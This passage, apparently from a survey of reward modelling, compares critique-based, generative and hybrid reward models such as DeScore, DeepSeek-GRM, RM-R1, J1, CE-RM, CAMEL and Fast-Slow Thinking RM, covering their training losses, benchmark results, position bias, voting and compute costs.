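A model can also write its critique and then write the score as a digit. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Think, then Score*, argue that this makes the score hard to train. Their reward model, DeScore, judges how well a generated video matches its text prompt, so the results may not carry over to language models' responses. The argument about training doesn't depend on video, though.

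Suppose the right rating is 5 and the model gives the token "5" a probability of 0.2. The usual training loss is −log 0.2, or about 1.61, whether the remaining 0.8 is on "4" or on "1". The loss treats the ratings as unrelated labels, so it doesn't penalise a near miss any less than a large error. Reinforcement learning has a related problem, because it makes a bad rating less likely without indicating whether the rating should have been higher or lower. With a continuous score, the Bradley–Terry loss does give a direction, since it raises the chosen video's score and lowers the rejected one's.

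Wang, Li and colleagues also argue that when a critique and its rating share one reward, reinforcement learning can't separate their contributions to a bad result, and that longer outputs make the updates noisier. Their proof that the noise grows at least in proportion to length assumes that the reward is independent of the individual token gradients, which is only an approximation.

The argument about ratings is right about the usual loss, but a separate reward head isn't the only remedy. *REAL* (2026) describes an earlier one, which takes the average rating under the model's own probabilities and penalises its squared distance from the truth:

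loss = (Σ k · P(k) − true rating)² − λ · log P(critique, rating)

In the example, putting the remaining 0.8 on "4" gives an average of 4.2 and a squared error of 0.64, while putting it on "1" gives an average of 1.8 and a squared error of 10.24. *TRACT* (2025) combines this kind of loss with written reasoning and reports significant improvements over earlier judges. The ordinal model in the previous section also gets a graded score from digit tokens.

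DeScore's solution is similar to CLoud's. An 8-billion-parameter model writes its reasoning, and a reward head then computes the score. In the first training stage, the Bradley–Terry loss trains the model on prewritten critiques, some of which are hidden at random so that the head also has to use the video. In the second stage, reinforcement learning improves the critiques, mainly by rewarding correct ratings of details such as subject and camera movement, while the Bradley–Terry loss keeps adjusting the score.

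The table gives accuracy, leaving out ties on VideoGen-Bench, a public set of 26,500 pairs of videos.

| Version | Study's own test pairs (%) | VideoGen-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar, no critique | 58.8 | 58.9 |
| First stage, critiques always shown | 61.5 | 65.4 |
| First stage, critiques hidden at random | 65.6 | 67.2 |
| Both stages, no Bradley–Terry loss in the second | 69.1 | 64.8 |
| Both stages, complete | 73.4 | 76.8 |
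| Generative, no reward head | 68.3 | 71.2 |

The first two rows are the cleanest evidence that critiques help, because the data and training settings match. The scalar version falls far short of the complete model partly because it was trained less, without the second stage. The fourth row resembles Ankner and colleagues' result. Reinforcement learning changed the critiques, the head didn't adapt to them, and accuracy on VideoGen-Bench fell below its first-stage level.

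DeScore beat the generative version by about 5 points on both tests. But the generative version compared two videos and picked one, because the training data contained preferences and no overall ratings. It never output a rating such as "5", "4" or "1", so the experiment didn't test the argument about rating tokens. The result gives some support to the broader case for training the score separately, although the two versions also differed in training data and in whether they took one video or two as input.

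### Misleading critiques and ignored ones

If a critique is wrong, a head that relies on it will be wrong too. In Ye and colleagues' study, the weakest critic lowered the smallest reward model's Reasoning score by 11 points. Averaging protects against occasional bad critiques but not against frequent ones. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the printed critique identifies an algebra error in a solution, but the average probability of "Yes" over the 32 critiques is 0.438, so many of the others must have missed the error or been inconclusive.

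Hiding critiques at random during training makes the head less dependent on them. It also makes the written reasoning a less reliable guide to the score, because a head that can score a video without a critique can also ignore one it is given. Wang, Li and colleagues show cases in which DeScore ranks videos correctly despite flawed reasoning.

When Yu and colleagues gave critiques to a small model and asked it to correct its answers, it reached 74.3% accuracy with Critic-RM's summarised critiques and 69.6% with CLoud's. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is therefore too harsh on Critic-RM when it describes both models' critiques as mainly a by-product of the reward, of little use for improving a response. However, a critique can help a reader fix an answer even if it had little influence on the reward.

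An example that Ankner and colleagues give from their 8-billion-parameter model shows how loose the connection between critique and score can be. The problem asks for the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal, which is −2. One response gets this right, and the other makes a sign error and arrives at −1. The critique of the wrong response misses the sign error and accepts −1 as the solution. Both critiques say the response should explain the quadratic formula. The reward head still ranked the two correctly, giving the right response 0.0027 and the wrong one −0.0149. The lower score may reflect the error in the response itself or the slightly cooler tone of its critique. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap amounts to only a 50.4% chance that the right answer is the better one.

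## Generative reward models: the judgement as text

A generative reward model outputs its verdict or score as part of its text, so any language model that follows instructions can act as one without further training. Training makes these models more accurate, but some problems come from the text format itself.

### Prompting an untrained model

Mahan and colleagues tested an untrained judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback. When the model had to name the better response immediately, it agreed with the labels on 52.25% of pairs, little better than guessing. When the prompt asked for reasoning first and the researchers took the majority verdict from 32 outputs, agreement rose to 67.75%. Most of the gain probably came from the reasoning, since voting added only 1.6 points in their tests on this dataset.

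Models trained on UltraFeedback, including an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, reached about 73–74%. A judge without this training applies the standards it picked up in earlier training, which may differ from the dataset's labels on, say, how much detail is too much.

### Training on verdicts and on reasoning

The simplest of Mahan and colleagues' training recipes, which they call GenRM, uses only the labels. The model reads the prompt and both responses, and training minimises

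loss = −log P(correct letter | prompt, response A, response B)

Their other recipes need examples of written reasoning, which preference datasets rarely contain, so the researchers generated them with a method called STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner). The model writes its reasoning and a verdict for each training pair, and the researchers keep the output only if the verdict matches the label. In STaR-SFT (supervised fine-tuning), they train the model to imitate the outputs they kept, then repeat the process with the updated model.

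STaR-DPO also uses the outputs that failed. It pairs an output that reached the right verdict with one that reached the wrong verdict on the same responses, then applies direct preference optimisation (DPO):

loss = −log σ(β · log[π(right) / π_ref(right)] − β · log[π(wrong) / π_ref(wrong)])

Here π(right) is the probability that the model gives to the whole output with the right verdict, and π_ref(right) is the probability before this training. The formula is the Bradley–Terry loss with the change in an output's log-probability in place of a score. At the start neither output's probability has changed, so the loss is −log σ(0), or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the right output and halves that of the wrong one, then with β = 1 the loss falls to −log σ(log 4), or about 0.22.

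| Version of the 8-billion-parameter judge | Accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained, verdict only | 52.25 |
| Untrained, reasoning first | 67.75 |
| GenRM, trained on verdicts only | about 73–74 |
| STaR-SFT | 67.4 |
| STaR-DPO | 73.9 |

STaR-SFT did not improve the model here. It trained the model to imitate outputs that it already tended to write, and included no mistakes marked as mistakes. Its filter also shares a weakness with Critic-RM's, since it checks the verdict but not the reasoning. STaR-DPO did much better, but it beat the version that writes no reasoning only on RewardBench, which is out-of-distribution for these models.

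On UltraInteract, a dataset of maths, coding and logic problems, STaR-DPO raised in-distribution accuracy from 68.8% to 90.2%. Scalar models trained on the same data reached about 94%.

Developers can also show the model the correct label and ask it to justify it. Training on such justifications matched STaR-DPO on familiar data but left the model worse than the untrained judge on RewardBench. Mahan and colleagues suspect that the justifications were too unlike what the model would write unaided. Their experiments with reasoning from GPT-4 fit this explanation. After one round of STaR-SFT on that reasoning, the small model scored 62.85% on UltraFeedback, below its untrained level. Two further rounds on its own reasoning raised its score to 71.73%, compared with 67.38% when all three rounds used its own reasoning.

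### DeepSeek-GRM and its principles

Liu and colleagues, who built DeepSeek-GRM, suspected that judges often go wrong by choosing poor criteria. They ran a pilot study with "principles", their term for criteria written for a particular prompt. GPT-4o wrote principles for each test prompt and then scored the responses, doing both four times. The researchers kept the principles that led to the correct ranking and gave them to two judges.

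On RewardBench's Chat Hard group, GPT-4o scored 76.1% without principles, 75.9% with its own unfiltered principles and 77.8% with the filtered ones. The smaller Gemma-2-27B scored 59.1%, 64.0% and 68.0% in the same three conditions. On IFEval, the part of PPE that checks whether responses follow explicit instructions, only the filtered principles helped either model.

The filter used the correct answers to the test questions, so some of the surviving principles may simply have favoured the right response. A later test avoided this problem by giving GPT-4o principles from the finished DeepSeek-GRM without filtering them against the test labels. GPT-4o scored 78.1% on Chat Hard and 58.3% on IFEval, slightly higher than with the filtered principles.

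Liu and colleagues call their training method Self-Principled Critique Tuning. It teaches a model to produce three things in order:

1. principles for the prompt, usually with weights
2. a critique of each response against those principles
3. a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for each response

In an example that Liu and colleagues chose to show their model's strengths, a student asks for a review of behavioural neuroscience with analogies and metaphors. The model weighted the depth of the analogies and coverage of the subject at 30% each, and clarity and engagement at 20% each. In its critique, it described one response as more comprehensive, scoring it 8, and the other as more creative in its analogies, scoring it 9. The label also favoured the more creative one, whereas the Bradley–Terry baseline gave it the lower score.

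Training begins with fine-tuning on filtered samples. A larger model, DeepSeek-V2.5, writes three samples for each training prompt, each containing principles, critiques and scores. The researchers discard a sample if the best response doesn't get the highest score, and they discard a prompt as too easy if all three samples are right. For prompts that the larger model gets wrong, they can also reveal the best response and sample once more. Revealing the answer sometimes produced critiques that skipped the analysis, particularly on reasoning tasks. This stage used 186,000 filtered samples and about 1.07 million ordinary instruction-following examples.

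Next comes reinforcement learning on 237,000 examples. The reward for each output is

- +1 if the best response gets a strictly higher score than every other response
- −1 otherwise

Some examples contain only one response, which the model must mark as correct (1) or incorrect (0). It earns +1 for matching the label.

Training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes four outputs for each example, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If three outputs are right and one is wrong, the average reward is 0.5, and each right output gets about +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. Training makes every token in an output more or less likely according to this normalised reward. If all four outputs are right, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from the example, which is another reason to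 remove easy examples.

This reward depends on the order of the scores, not their size. Scores of 9 and 2 earn the same reward as 7 and 6, so the reward teaches the model what a 7 should mean only in the single-response examples.

The overall score below is the average of RewardBench, the two halves of PPE, and RMB.

| Version of DeepSeek-GRM (27 billion parameters) | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 69.9 |
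| No principles | 67.5 |
| No filtered samples, reinforcement learning only | 68.7 |
| Filtered samples, no reinforcement learning | 68.8 |
| Neither | 66.1 |

Filtered samples and reinforcement learning each add about 2.6 points alone, but together they add 3.8, so their benefits overlap. The principles add 2.4 points, more than the model's lead over the Bradley–Terry baseline, which scored 68.6. In the pilot, GPT-4o's own principles didn't help it, so the benefit seems to depend on training the model to write good ones.

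Removing the ordinary instruction data caused the largest loss, lowering the fine-tuned model's score from 68.8 to 63.3. DeepSeek-GRM starts from a pretrained model with no instruction training, so it still has to learn to follow a scoring prompt.

Liu and colleagues also trained a pairwise judge in the same way, and it scored 67.8. Their tables label it "LLM-as-a-Judge", though that term usually means an untrained judge. It could use only the paired examples during reinforcement learning, so comparing it with DeepSeek-GRM doesn't isolate the effect of pointwise scoring.

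### RM-R1 and J1: longer reasoning before the verdict

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains pairwise judges to reason differently about different tasks. The model first classifies the prompt as "chat" or "reasoning". For a chat prompt, it writes a rubric of weighted criteria and justifies the weights. For a reasoning prompt, it solves the problem itself and checks both responses against its own solution. It then compares the responses, quoting or summarising them as it goes, and ends with a letter naming the better one.

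Training starts with about 8,700 examples of reasoning from stronger models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Reinforcement learning then gives a reward of +1 for the right verdict and −1 for the wrong one. Chen and colleagues added the parts of the method to Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct one at a time and measured accuracy on RewardBench.

| Version | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
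| Untrained | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| … with rubrics | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| … and task classification | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| … and stronger models' reasoning (RM-R1) | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

Reinforcement learning accounted for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained, and each later addition contributed less than one point. Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient. The borrowed reasoning did restore most of the accuracy that the other versions had lost on ordinary chat.

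Chen and colleagues also trained the same base model to output only the verdict. It reached 90.9% on RewardBench, almost level with RM-R1, but on RMB it scored 65.9% against RM-R1's 73.0%. They attribute RM-R1's advantage to its reasoning, but RM-R1 was also trained with reinforcement learning and examples from stronger models, while the verdict-only version learned by imitating labels.

An example from RM-R1 shows how a rubric can change which response a model chooses. The prompt is a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Response A is a bare list of eleven symptoms, and response B explains seven. A model trained without the borrowed reasoning chose A, describing it as comprehensive and well organised. RM-R1's rubric gave accuracy a weight of 40%. Its judgement was that "painful red or yellow skin lesions" and vision loss are not typical symptoms, and it chose B, which was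 also the labelled preference. The objection to vision loss is doubtful, because sickle-cell disease can damage the retina.

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained judges by reinforcement learning without any human preference labels. Its 22,000 preference pairs came from two sources. For 17,000 real user prompts, a language model altered the request and answered the altered version, so the rejected response was plausible but answered the wrong question. For 5,000 maths problems, the rejected response had a wrong final answer. The labels for the user prompts rest on the assumption that an answer to an altered request is always worse.

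EvalPlanner, an earlier judge, used the same pairs and base models but was trained with DPO, so comparing it with J1 comes close to isolating the effect of the training method. Averaged over the two halves of PPE, J1 scored 59.8% to EvalPlanner's 54.1% with 8 billion parameters, and 69.6% to 67.9% with 70 billion. On RewardBench, J1 scored 2.7 points higher than EvalPlanner with 8 billion parameters and 0.5 points lower with 70 billion.

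J1's standard reward is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. When Whitehouse and colleagues penalised wrong verdicts instead, accuracy fell from 73.4% to 70.8% on RM-Bench but rose from 42.0% to 44.9% on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs. Standard GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which makes rewards of 1 and 0 equivalent to rewards of 1 and −1. These differences are therefore probably random variation between training runs, and gaps of two or three points between other versions of such judges could be random too.

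### CE-RM: choosing the criteria before reading the responses

A judge that chooses its criteria while reading a single response can apply different standards to different responses. In the ocean example, it might reward brevity in "Dolphin and shark." and detail in the fuller answer, and give both an 8. DeepSeek-GRM reduces this risk by processing all the responses together. *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) instead generates the criteria from the prompt alone, then scores each response separately against the same list.

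They first tried this with an untrained model, Qwen3-Max, on benchmarks with different numbers of responses per prompt.

| | RewardBench (2 responses) | RewardBench 2 (4) | RM-Bench (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit criteria | 90.0 | 76.7 | 79.8 |
| Criteria written for each response | 90.3 | 78.8 | 81.5 |
| One set of criteria for all responses | 90.6 | 79.8 | 83.0 |

The benefit of sharing one set grows from 0.3 to 1.5 points as the number of responses rises. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so the number of responses may not be the only reason.

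CE-RM-4B has 4 billion parameters and was trained on about 5,700 preference pairs. These pairs have no scores, so Hu and colleagues derived rewards from comparisons. For each prompt, the model writes four sets of criteria and uses each set to evaluate the chosen and rejected responses twice. The reward for a set of criteria is the share of comparisons in which the chosen response scores higher. If the chosen response gets 8 and 7 and the rejected one gets 7 and 6, the chosen response wins three of the four comparisons and ties the other, so the criteria get a reward of 0.75. Each evaluation also gets its own reward. The evaluation that gave the chosen response an 8 gets 1 because 8 is higher than both rejected scores, and the one that gave it a 7 gets 0.5 because 7 is higher than only one of them.

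Average accuracy on the three benchmarks above rose from 72.8% for the untrained 4-billion-parameter model to 76.5% after fine-tuning on examples from Qwen3-Max, and to 81.1% after reinforcement learning. Training also made the scores more consistent, reducing their variance from 1.42 to 0.44 when the model wrote new criteria and rescored the same response. Better criteria explain only part of the gain in accuracy, because the final model still reached 80.0% when it used criteria from the version without reinforcement learning.

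### Unreadable output and tied scores

The program that extracts a reward can fail even when the critique is sound. It finds no usable reward if the model reaches its length limit before giving a verdict, or gives one score for two responses. How often this happens varies greatly between models.

Developers handle badly formatted evaluations in different ways during training. Hu and colleagues set the reward for them to zero. Chen and colleagues tried rewarding the correct format separately, as did Whitehouse and colleagues, and neither group saw a clear benefit. Liu and colleagues used a stronger KL penalty to hold the model to the format it had already learned. They also wanted to stop the model from collapsing on some kinds of test, such as RewardBench's Chat group, as it tended to do with weaker penalties.

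Ties are a problem even when the output is readable, because a scale from 1 to 10 has few values and two competent responses often get the same score. In one example from Liu and colleagues, one of two short programs is correct and the other adds an extra term. DeepSeek-GRM's first critique reported an error in both and gave both an 8. To pick a winner on benchmarks, the researchers shuffle the responses and take the first with the highest score, which breaks ties at random. Averaging scores over several outputs also separates many ties.

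A finer scale helps only up to a point. Hu and colleagues had CE-RM score in half points from 0 to 10. In early tests with steps of 0.1, the scores often diverged from the evidence in the critique.

### The order of the answers

A pairwise judge that must choose A or B can't produce a tie, but its choice may depend on which response comes first. On JudgeBench, untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right on 67.4% of pairs in one order and 42.3% in the other. It was right in both orders on only 32.3%.

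Whitehouse and colleagues tried two remedies: training on every pair in both orders, and rewarding the model only when it reached the right verdict in both. The table shows results on the correctness half of PPE.

| Judge | Right, original order (%) | Right, swapped order (%) | Right in both (%) | Verdict changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, untrained | 54.7 | 54.1 | 30.2 | 44.1 |
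| J1 8B, one random order per pair | 58.3 | 57.6 | 38.3 | 36.7 |
| J1 8B, both orders | 59.2 | 58.4 | 39.1 | 36.8 |
| J1 8B, reward only if both are right | 58.4 | 58.2 | 43.9 | 28.7 |
| J1 70B, both orders | 72.9 | 72.3 | 61.2 | 21.9 |

Training on both orders made almost no difference here, though it helped on JudgeBench. The stricter reward made verdicts more stable without making them more accurate in a single order. Even the 70-billion-parameter judge changed its verdict on more than a fifth of pairs. Researchers commonly report accuracy for a single random order, which doesn't show how often verdicts change when the order is reversed. The untrained judge was equally accurate in both orders in this test, yet nearly half its verdicts changed.

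Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise version of J1 on the same pairs. It scores each response separately, so order can't affect the result, and both outputs earn the reward if the chosen response gets the higher score. It ranked 53.8% of the PPE pairs correctly and tied on 9.4%, while the best 8-billion-parameter pairwise version got 43.9% right in both orders. Counting half the ties as correct gives the pointwise version an accuracy of 58.5%, almost the same as the pairwise version's in a single order. On this test, pointwise scoring made the judgements consistent but no more accurate.

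Pointwise scores can still depend on the order of the responses if the model reads them together, as DeepSeek-GRM does. Liu and colleagues therefore shuffle the responses before each sample.

### Right verdicts with unsupported reasons

All the reinforcement learning described so far rewards the final verdict or score and ignores the reasoning before it. In their work on natural language human feedback, Wang and colleagues argue that this is much riskier for judging than for mathematics. A wrong argument rarely leads to the right number, but a judge choosing between two responses can guess and be right half the time. Suppose a judge finds the decisive reason for 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest. It will be right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its right verdicts will be guesses.

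In one example, about the causes of the French Revolution, the judge called both responses factually correct and chose A for its better structure. The human annotator also preferred A, but because B contained historical errors.

Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens using HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators explained their preferences. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each judge's critique with the annotator's. The critique was flawed in 26.1% of correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 33.6% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% of those from a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. For maths problems, correct answers with invalid reasoning were very rare.

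These rates are probably too high, because a valid reason that the annotator didn't mention can count as a flaw. Wang and colleagues checked the measure against 49 critiques they had labelled by hand. When Gemini compared the main points of the judge's critique with those of the human one, it agreed with the hand labels 92% of the time. When it assessed the judge's critique alone, agreement fell to 73%, so another language model is a poor substitute for human reasons here.

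A reason can also be unsupported because the judge cannot check it. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user complains that the cryptocurrency prices in an earlier answer were wrong. One response admits to having no live data and explains where to find it. The other supplies new "real-time" prices. In its critique, DeepSeek-GRM rated the second response well for price accuracy, which it couldn't verify, but it still preferred the first by 7 to 5. The benchmark counts this as an error because it labels the response with the new prices as better. That label is questionable, so the verdict may be better than either the critique or the label.

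Wang and colleagues' remedy is to reward the critique as well:

- −1 if the output is unreadable
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is right
- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and the critique sufficiently matches the annotator's main points

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets the value of a good critique. Few datasets contain human critiques, so a second model learns from HelpSteer3 to predict this reward and supplies it for the other training data. The second model has to keep learning because the judge's critiques change during training, which makes a fixed predictor less accurate.

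The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 63.4% over seven tests, compared with 61.6% for a version that learned from verdicts alone. (The paper reports an average of 64.8% for the new judge, but the seven scores average 63.4%.) The critiques changed more noticeably than the accuracy. On HelpSteer3, the new judge used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, while the verdict-only version used 1,633. Words such as "incorrect" and "unrelated" became more common, and general praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear" became rarer. Rewarding good critiques even when the verdict was wrong reduced the average to 62.8%.

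## Repeated sampling, cost and mixed designs

A generative judge can generate a different critique each time it evaluates the same responses. Voting over several critiques can cancel some of their individual errors, but it multiplies the compute needed for each judgement. Some recent models therefore generate a critique only when a quick verdict looks unreliable.

### How each family combines its judgements

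A scalar model gives the same score every time, so repeating it adds nothing. For the other families, Liu and colleagues set out the usual rules for combining k judgements:

- A semi-scalar model averages its scores: (1/k) · Σ S_j.
- A pairwise generative model takes a majority, choosing the response that wins most of the k verdicts.
- A pointwise generative model adds up each response's scores: Σ S_j.

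Suppose a pointwise judge scores responses A and B four times.

| Sample | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Sum | 28 | 27 |

A wins by one point, although it tied with B in the first sample and scored lower in the second. Summing also gives finer grades. A single score from 1 to 10 has ten possible values, while the sum of four such scores has 37 and the sum of 32 has 289.

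A pairwise judge couldn't record the tie in the first sample, so if its other verdicts matched the table, the count would be either 3–1 for A or 2–2. Counting verdicts also ignores how far apart the responses are. Summing the scores includes these margins, but makes the result sensitive to a single stray score. If the second critique had given B a 9, B would have won by 29 to 28 despite losing two samples and winning only one.

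Voting removes only the errors that vary between samples. Suppose a judge is right 60% of the time on one pair and 40% of the time on another, with independent samples. Taking the majority of nine samples raises the first to 73% and lowers the second to 27%. Voting therefore helps overall only if the judge is right more than half the time on most of the pairs it is unsure about.

### What sampling adds to DeepSeek-GRM

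Liu and colleagues compared several models on the overall score from the previous section. The table includes greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so it produces one fixed output. The pairwise judge is the one they trained in the same way as DeepSeek-GRM.

| Model | Greedy | 1 sample | 8 samples | Gain from 1 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLoud | 68.7 | 68.5 | 68.8 | +0.3 |
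| Pairwise judge, majority | 67.8 | 67.0 | 67.6 | +0.6 |
| Pairwise judge, token probabilities | – | 67.0 | 68.1 | +1.1 |
| DeepSeek-GRM before reinforcement learning | 68.8 | 67.8 | 69.3 | +1.5 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 69.9 | 67.9 | 70.6 | +2.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM with a meta reward model | – | 67.9 | 72.0 | +4.1 |

CLoud gains least from repeated sampling because its scores barely vary, even when its critiques differ a lot. The pairwise judge gains more when its verdicts are weighted by token probability, which restores some information about margins.

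The last column overstates the benefit of voting, because a single sample is a weak baseline. DeepSeek-GRM scores 2.0 points higher with greedy decoding than with one sample, using the same compute. Voting over eight samples scores only 0.7 points higher than greedy decoding, and voting over 32 samples scores 71.0, which is 1.1 points higher. The pairwise judge's majority vote over eight samples is slightly worse than its single greedy output.

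Liu and colleagues suggest that voting works because each sample contains its own principles, and so a different perspective on the responses. Their results give this little support, since voting over eight samples without principles still added 0.5 points to the greedy score.

The gains also depend on the task. Going from one sample to 32 added 5.3 points on RMB and 3.3 on RewardBench, but only 0.9 on the correctness half of PPE. A judge that can't solve a problem probably makes similar mistakes in most of its critiques, and voting can't remove those.

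On RewardBench, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 88.5% by voting over 32 outputs, about the same as the 88.4% a 671-billion-parameter version scored with greedy decoding. Liu and colleagues conclude that sampling can be more effective than using a larger model. But the larger version was trained without reinforcement learning and on much less fine-tuning data. It also uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so 32 outputs from the smaller model take over 20 times as much computation as one from the larger.

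### A scalar model that filters the critiques

The largest gains came from a second model, which Liu and colleagues call a meta reward model. It reads the principles and critique in each sample and predicts whether they led to the correct ranking. The system discards the half of the samples with the lowest predictions and adds up the scores in the rest. Liu and colleagues trained the meta model partly on examples from DeepSeek-GRM so that it would learn to recognise that model's mistakes.

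The researchers also varied how many of 32 samples the system kept.

| Samples kept | RewardBench | PPE, human choices | PPE, correctness | RMB | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| Best 16 | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |
| Best 8 | 89.7 | 67.2 | 64.7 | 69.1 | 72.7 |
| Best 1 | 88.5 | 67.1 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 71.5 |

Voting with only the best 16 samples scores 1.8 points higher than plain voting, a larger gain than plain voting makes over greedy decoding. The meta model is a scalar reward model built on the same 27-billion-parameter base. The study's best result for a generative reward model therefore depends on a scalar model that reads critiques, much as CLoud's reward head does.

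Keeping fewer samples gives the meta model more influence. Accuracy then rises on the correctness half of PPE and eventually falls on RMB, moving towards the results of the scalar Bradley–Terry baseline (66.7% and 57.9% respectively). Keeping only one sample also leaves more ties, so the meta model's influence may not explain the whole drop on RMB.

### Total computation and waiting time

The following illustrative count uses realistic lengths to show how much computation written critiques add to a judgement. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average input of about 600 tokens on RewardBench, including both responses. *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average output of about 900 tokens on the same benchmark for one version of RM-R1. The count weights input and output tokens equally because a model does roughly the same amount of computation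 for each.

| Judgement | Tokens processed | Relative computation | Steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | 600 | 1 | 1 |
| One critique | 1,500 | 2.5 | about 900 |
| 8 critiques in parallel | 7,800 | 13 | about 900 |
| 32 critiques in parallel | 29,400 | 49 | about 900 |

The count assumes that the models are the same size and that the judge reads the input once and reuses that work for every sample. DeepSeek-GRM can't reuse much of it, because it shuffles the responses before each sample. Eight samples would then take 20 times the computation of one score, and 32 would take 80 times. A meta reward model adds another pass over each critique.

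Waiting time follows the last column of the table. A model can read all 600 tokens in one step but has to write its critique one token at a time. Parallel samples don't add steps, so the delay depends only on the longest one. Wu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model took 0.12 seconds to give a quick verdict and 27 seconds when it reasoned first, a ratio of about 230. That is far more than the 2.5 in the table, probably because writing one critique at a time leaves most of a processor's capacity idle. Judging many pairs together would use the hardware better.

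Liu and colleagues point out that eight parallel samples take little longer than one. This is true when a developer has spare processors, but in a large training run the processors are already busy, so total computation matters more. Liu and colleagues also say that the inefficiency of generative models limits their use in reinforcement learning.

Training requires many judgements. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained a policy on about 20,000 prompts with four responses each, which gave about 117,000 pairs to compare. At Wu and colleagues' speeds, one processor judging one pair at a time would need about four hours for quick verdicts and 37 days for verdicts with reasoning.

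### Sending only uncertain pairs to a judge

Xu and colleagues reduced this cost by combining two models. A scalar pairwise model with 8 billion parameters compares every pair, and DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, judges only the uncertain ones.

A reward model can be uncertain because the two responses are about equally good, or because the pair is unlike its training data. Xu and colleagues argue that a stronger judge helps mainly in the second case. Their router therefore measures how far the pair's hidden state lies from those of the training pairs, rather than how close the two scores are.

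On RM-Bench, the scalar model alone was right on 68.0% of pairs. Sending the most uncertain 44% to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% for the same number chosen at random. Having DeepSeek-R1 judge every pair raised accuracy to 88.1%, but took 5,642 seconds instead of 3,007. Routing raised accuracy by about 24 points in both maths and code, by 6.1 in chat and by only 1.5 in safety, where the scalar model was already right on 91.2% of pairs.

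### CAMEL and Fast-Slow Thinking RM

Two designs from 2026 put both kinds of judgement in one model. The model first gives a quick verdict by choosing the token "A" or "B". It generates a critique and a second verdict only if the probabilities of the two tokens indicate that the first verdict is uncertain. The quick step takes about as much compute as a scalar model.

CAMEL is a 14-billion-parameter model with a single routing signal:

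c = |log P(A) − log P(B)|

By default, the model keeps its quick verdict if c is at least 5, which corresponds to odds of about 148 to 1 in favour of one response. If it gives A a probability of 0.95 and B 0.05, c is only 2.9, so it writes a critique.

One example from Zhu and colleagues asks about F-centres, defects that give some crystals their colour. Response A correctly says that they are electrons trapped where a negative ion is missing, while response B says that the missing ion is positive. The quick verdict favoured B with a c of 1.62, or odds of about 5 to 1. The critique identified the error and changed the verdict to A.

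To teach the model to correct itself, Zhu and colleagues trained it on each pair twice, once with "A" forced as the first verdict and once with "B", and rewarded only the final verdict. Their results suggest that this technique is not crucial, although they call it that. A version without it averaged 82.7% when it reconsidered every pair, almost the same as CAMEL's 82.9%.

Fast-Slow Thinking RM comes in versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues first trained the quick verdict with a form of the Bradley–Terry loss, then used reinforcement learning to train the critique. Adding the word "tie" to the prompt makes the model write one. The design has two routing signals:

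- the gap between the probabilities, |P(A) − P(B)|
- the average of −log P over the 20 most probable tokens other than "A" and "B", which falls when the model gives more probability to irrelevant tokens

The threshold for each signal is its average over the training pairs the model judged correctly. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the gap threshold is 0.642, which is roughly a split of 82% to 18%.

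The paper states that the model writes a critique only when both signals are below their thresholds. Under that rule, using both signals should save more tokens than using either alone. On RewardBench, however, using both saved 39.1% of tokens, while the gap alone saved 57.7% and the second signal alone saved 42.9%. These results make more sense if the model writes a critique when either signal is low.

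### Accuracy and savings

The table compares each design with versions that always or never write a critique. JudgeBench is the set of difficult pairs from the previous section.

| Model | RewardBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) | JudgeBench (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL, never | 90.5 | 74.8 | 65.2 | 76.8 |
| CAMEL, when uncertain | 92.4 | 81.9 | 69.1 | 81.1 |
| CAMEL, always | 92.8 | 84.2 | 71.6 | 82.9 |
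| Fast-Slow 8B, never | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 |
| Fast-Slow 8B, when uncertain | 92.0 | 87.9 | 73.0 | 84.3 |
| Fast-Slow 8B, always | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 |

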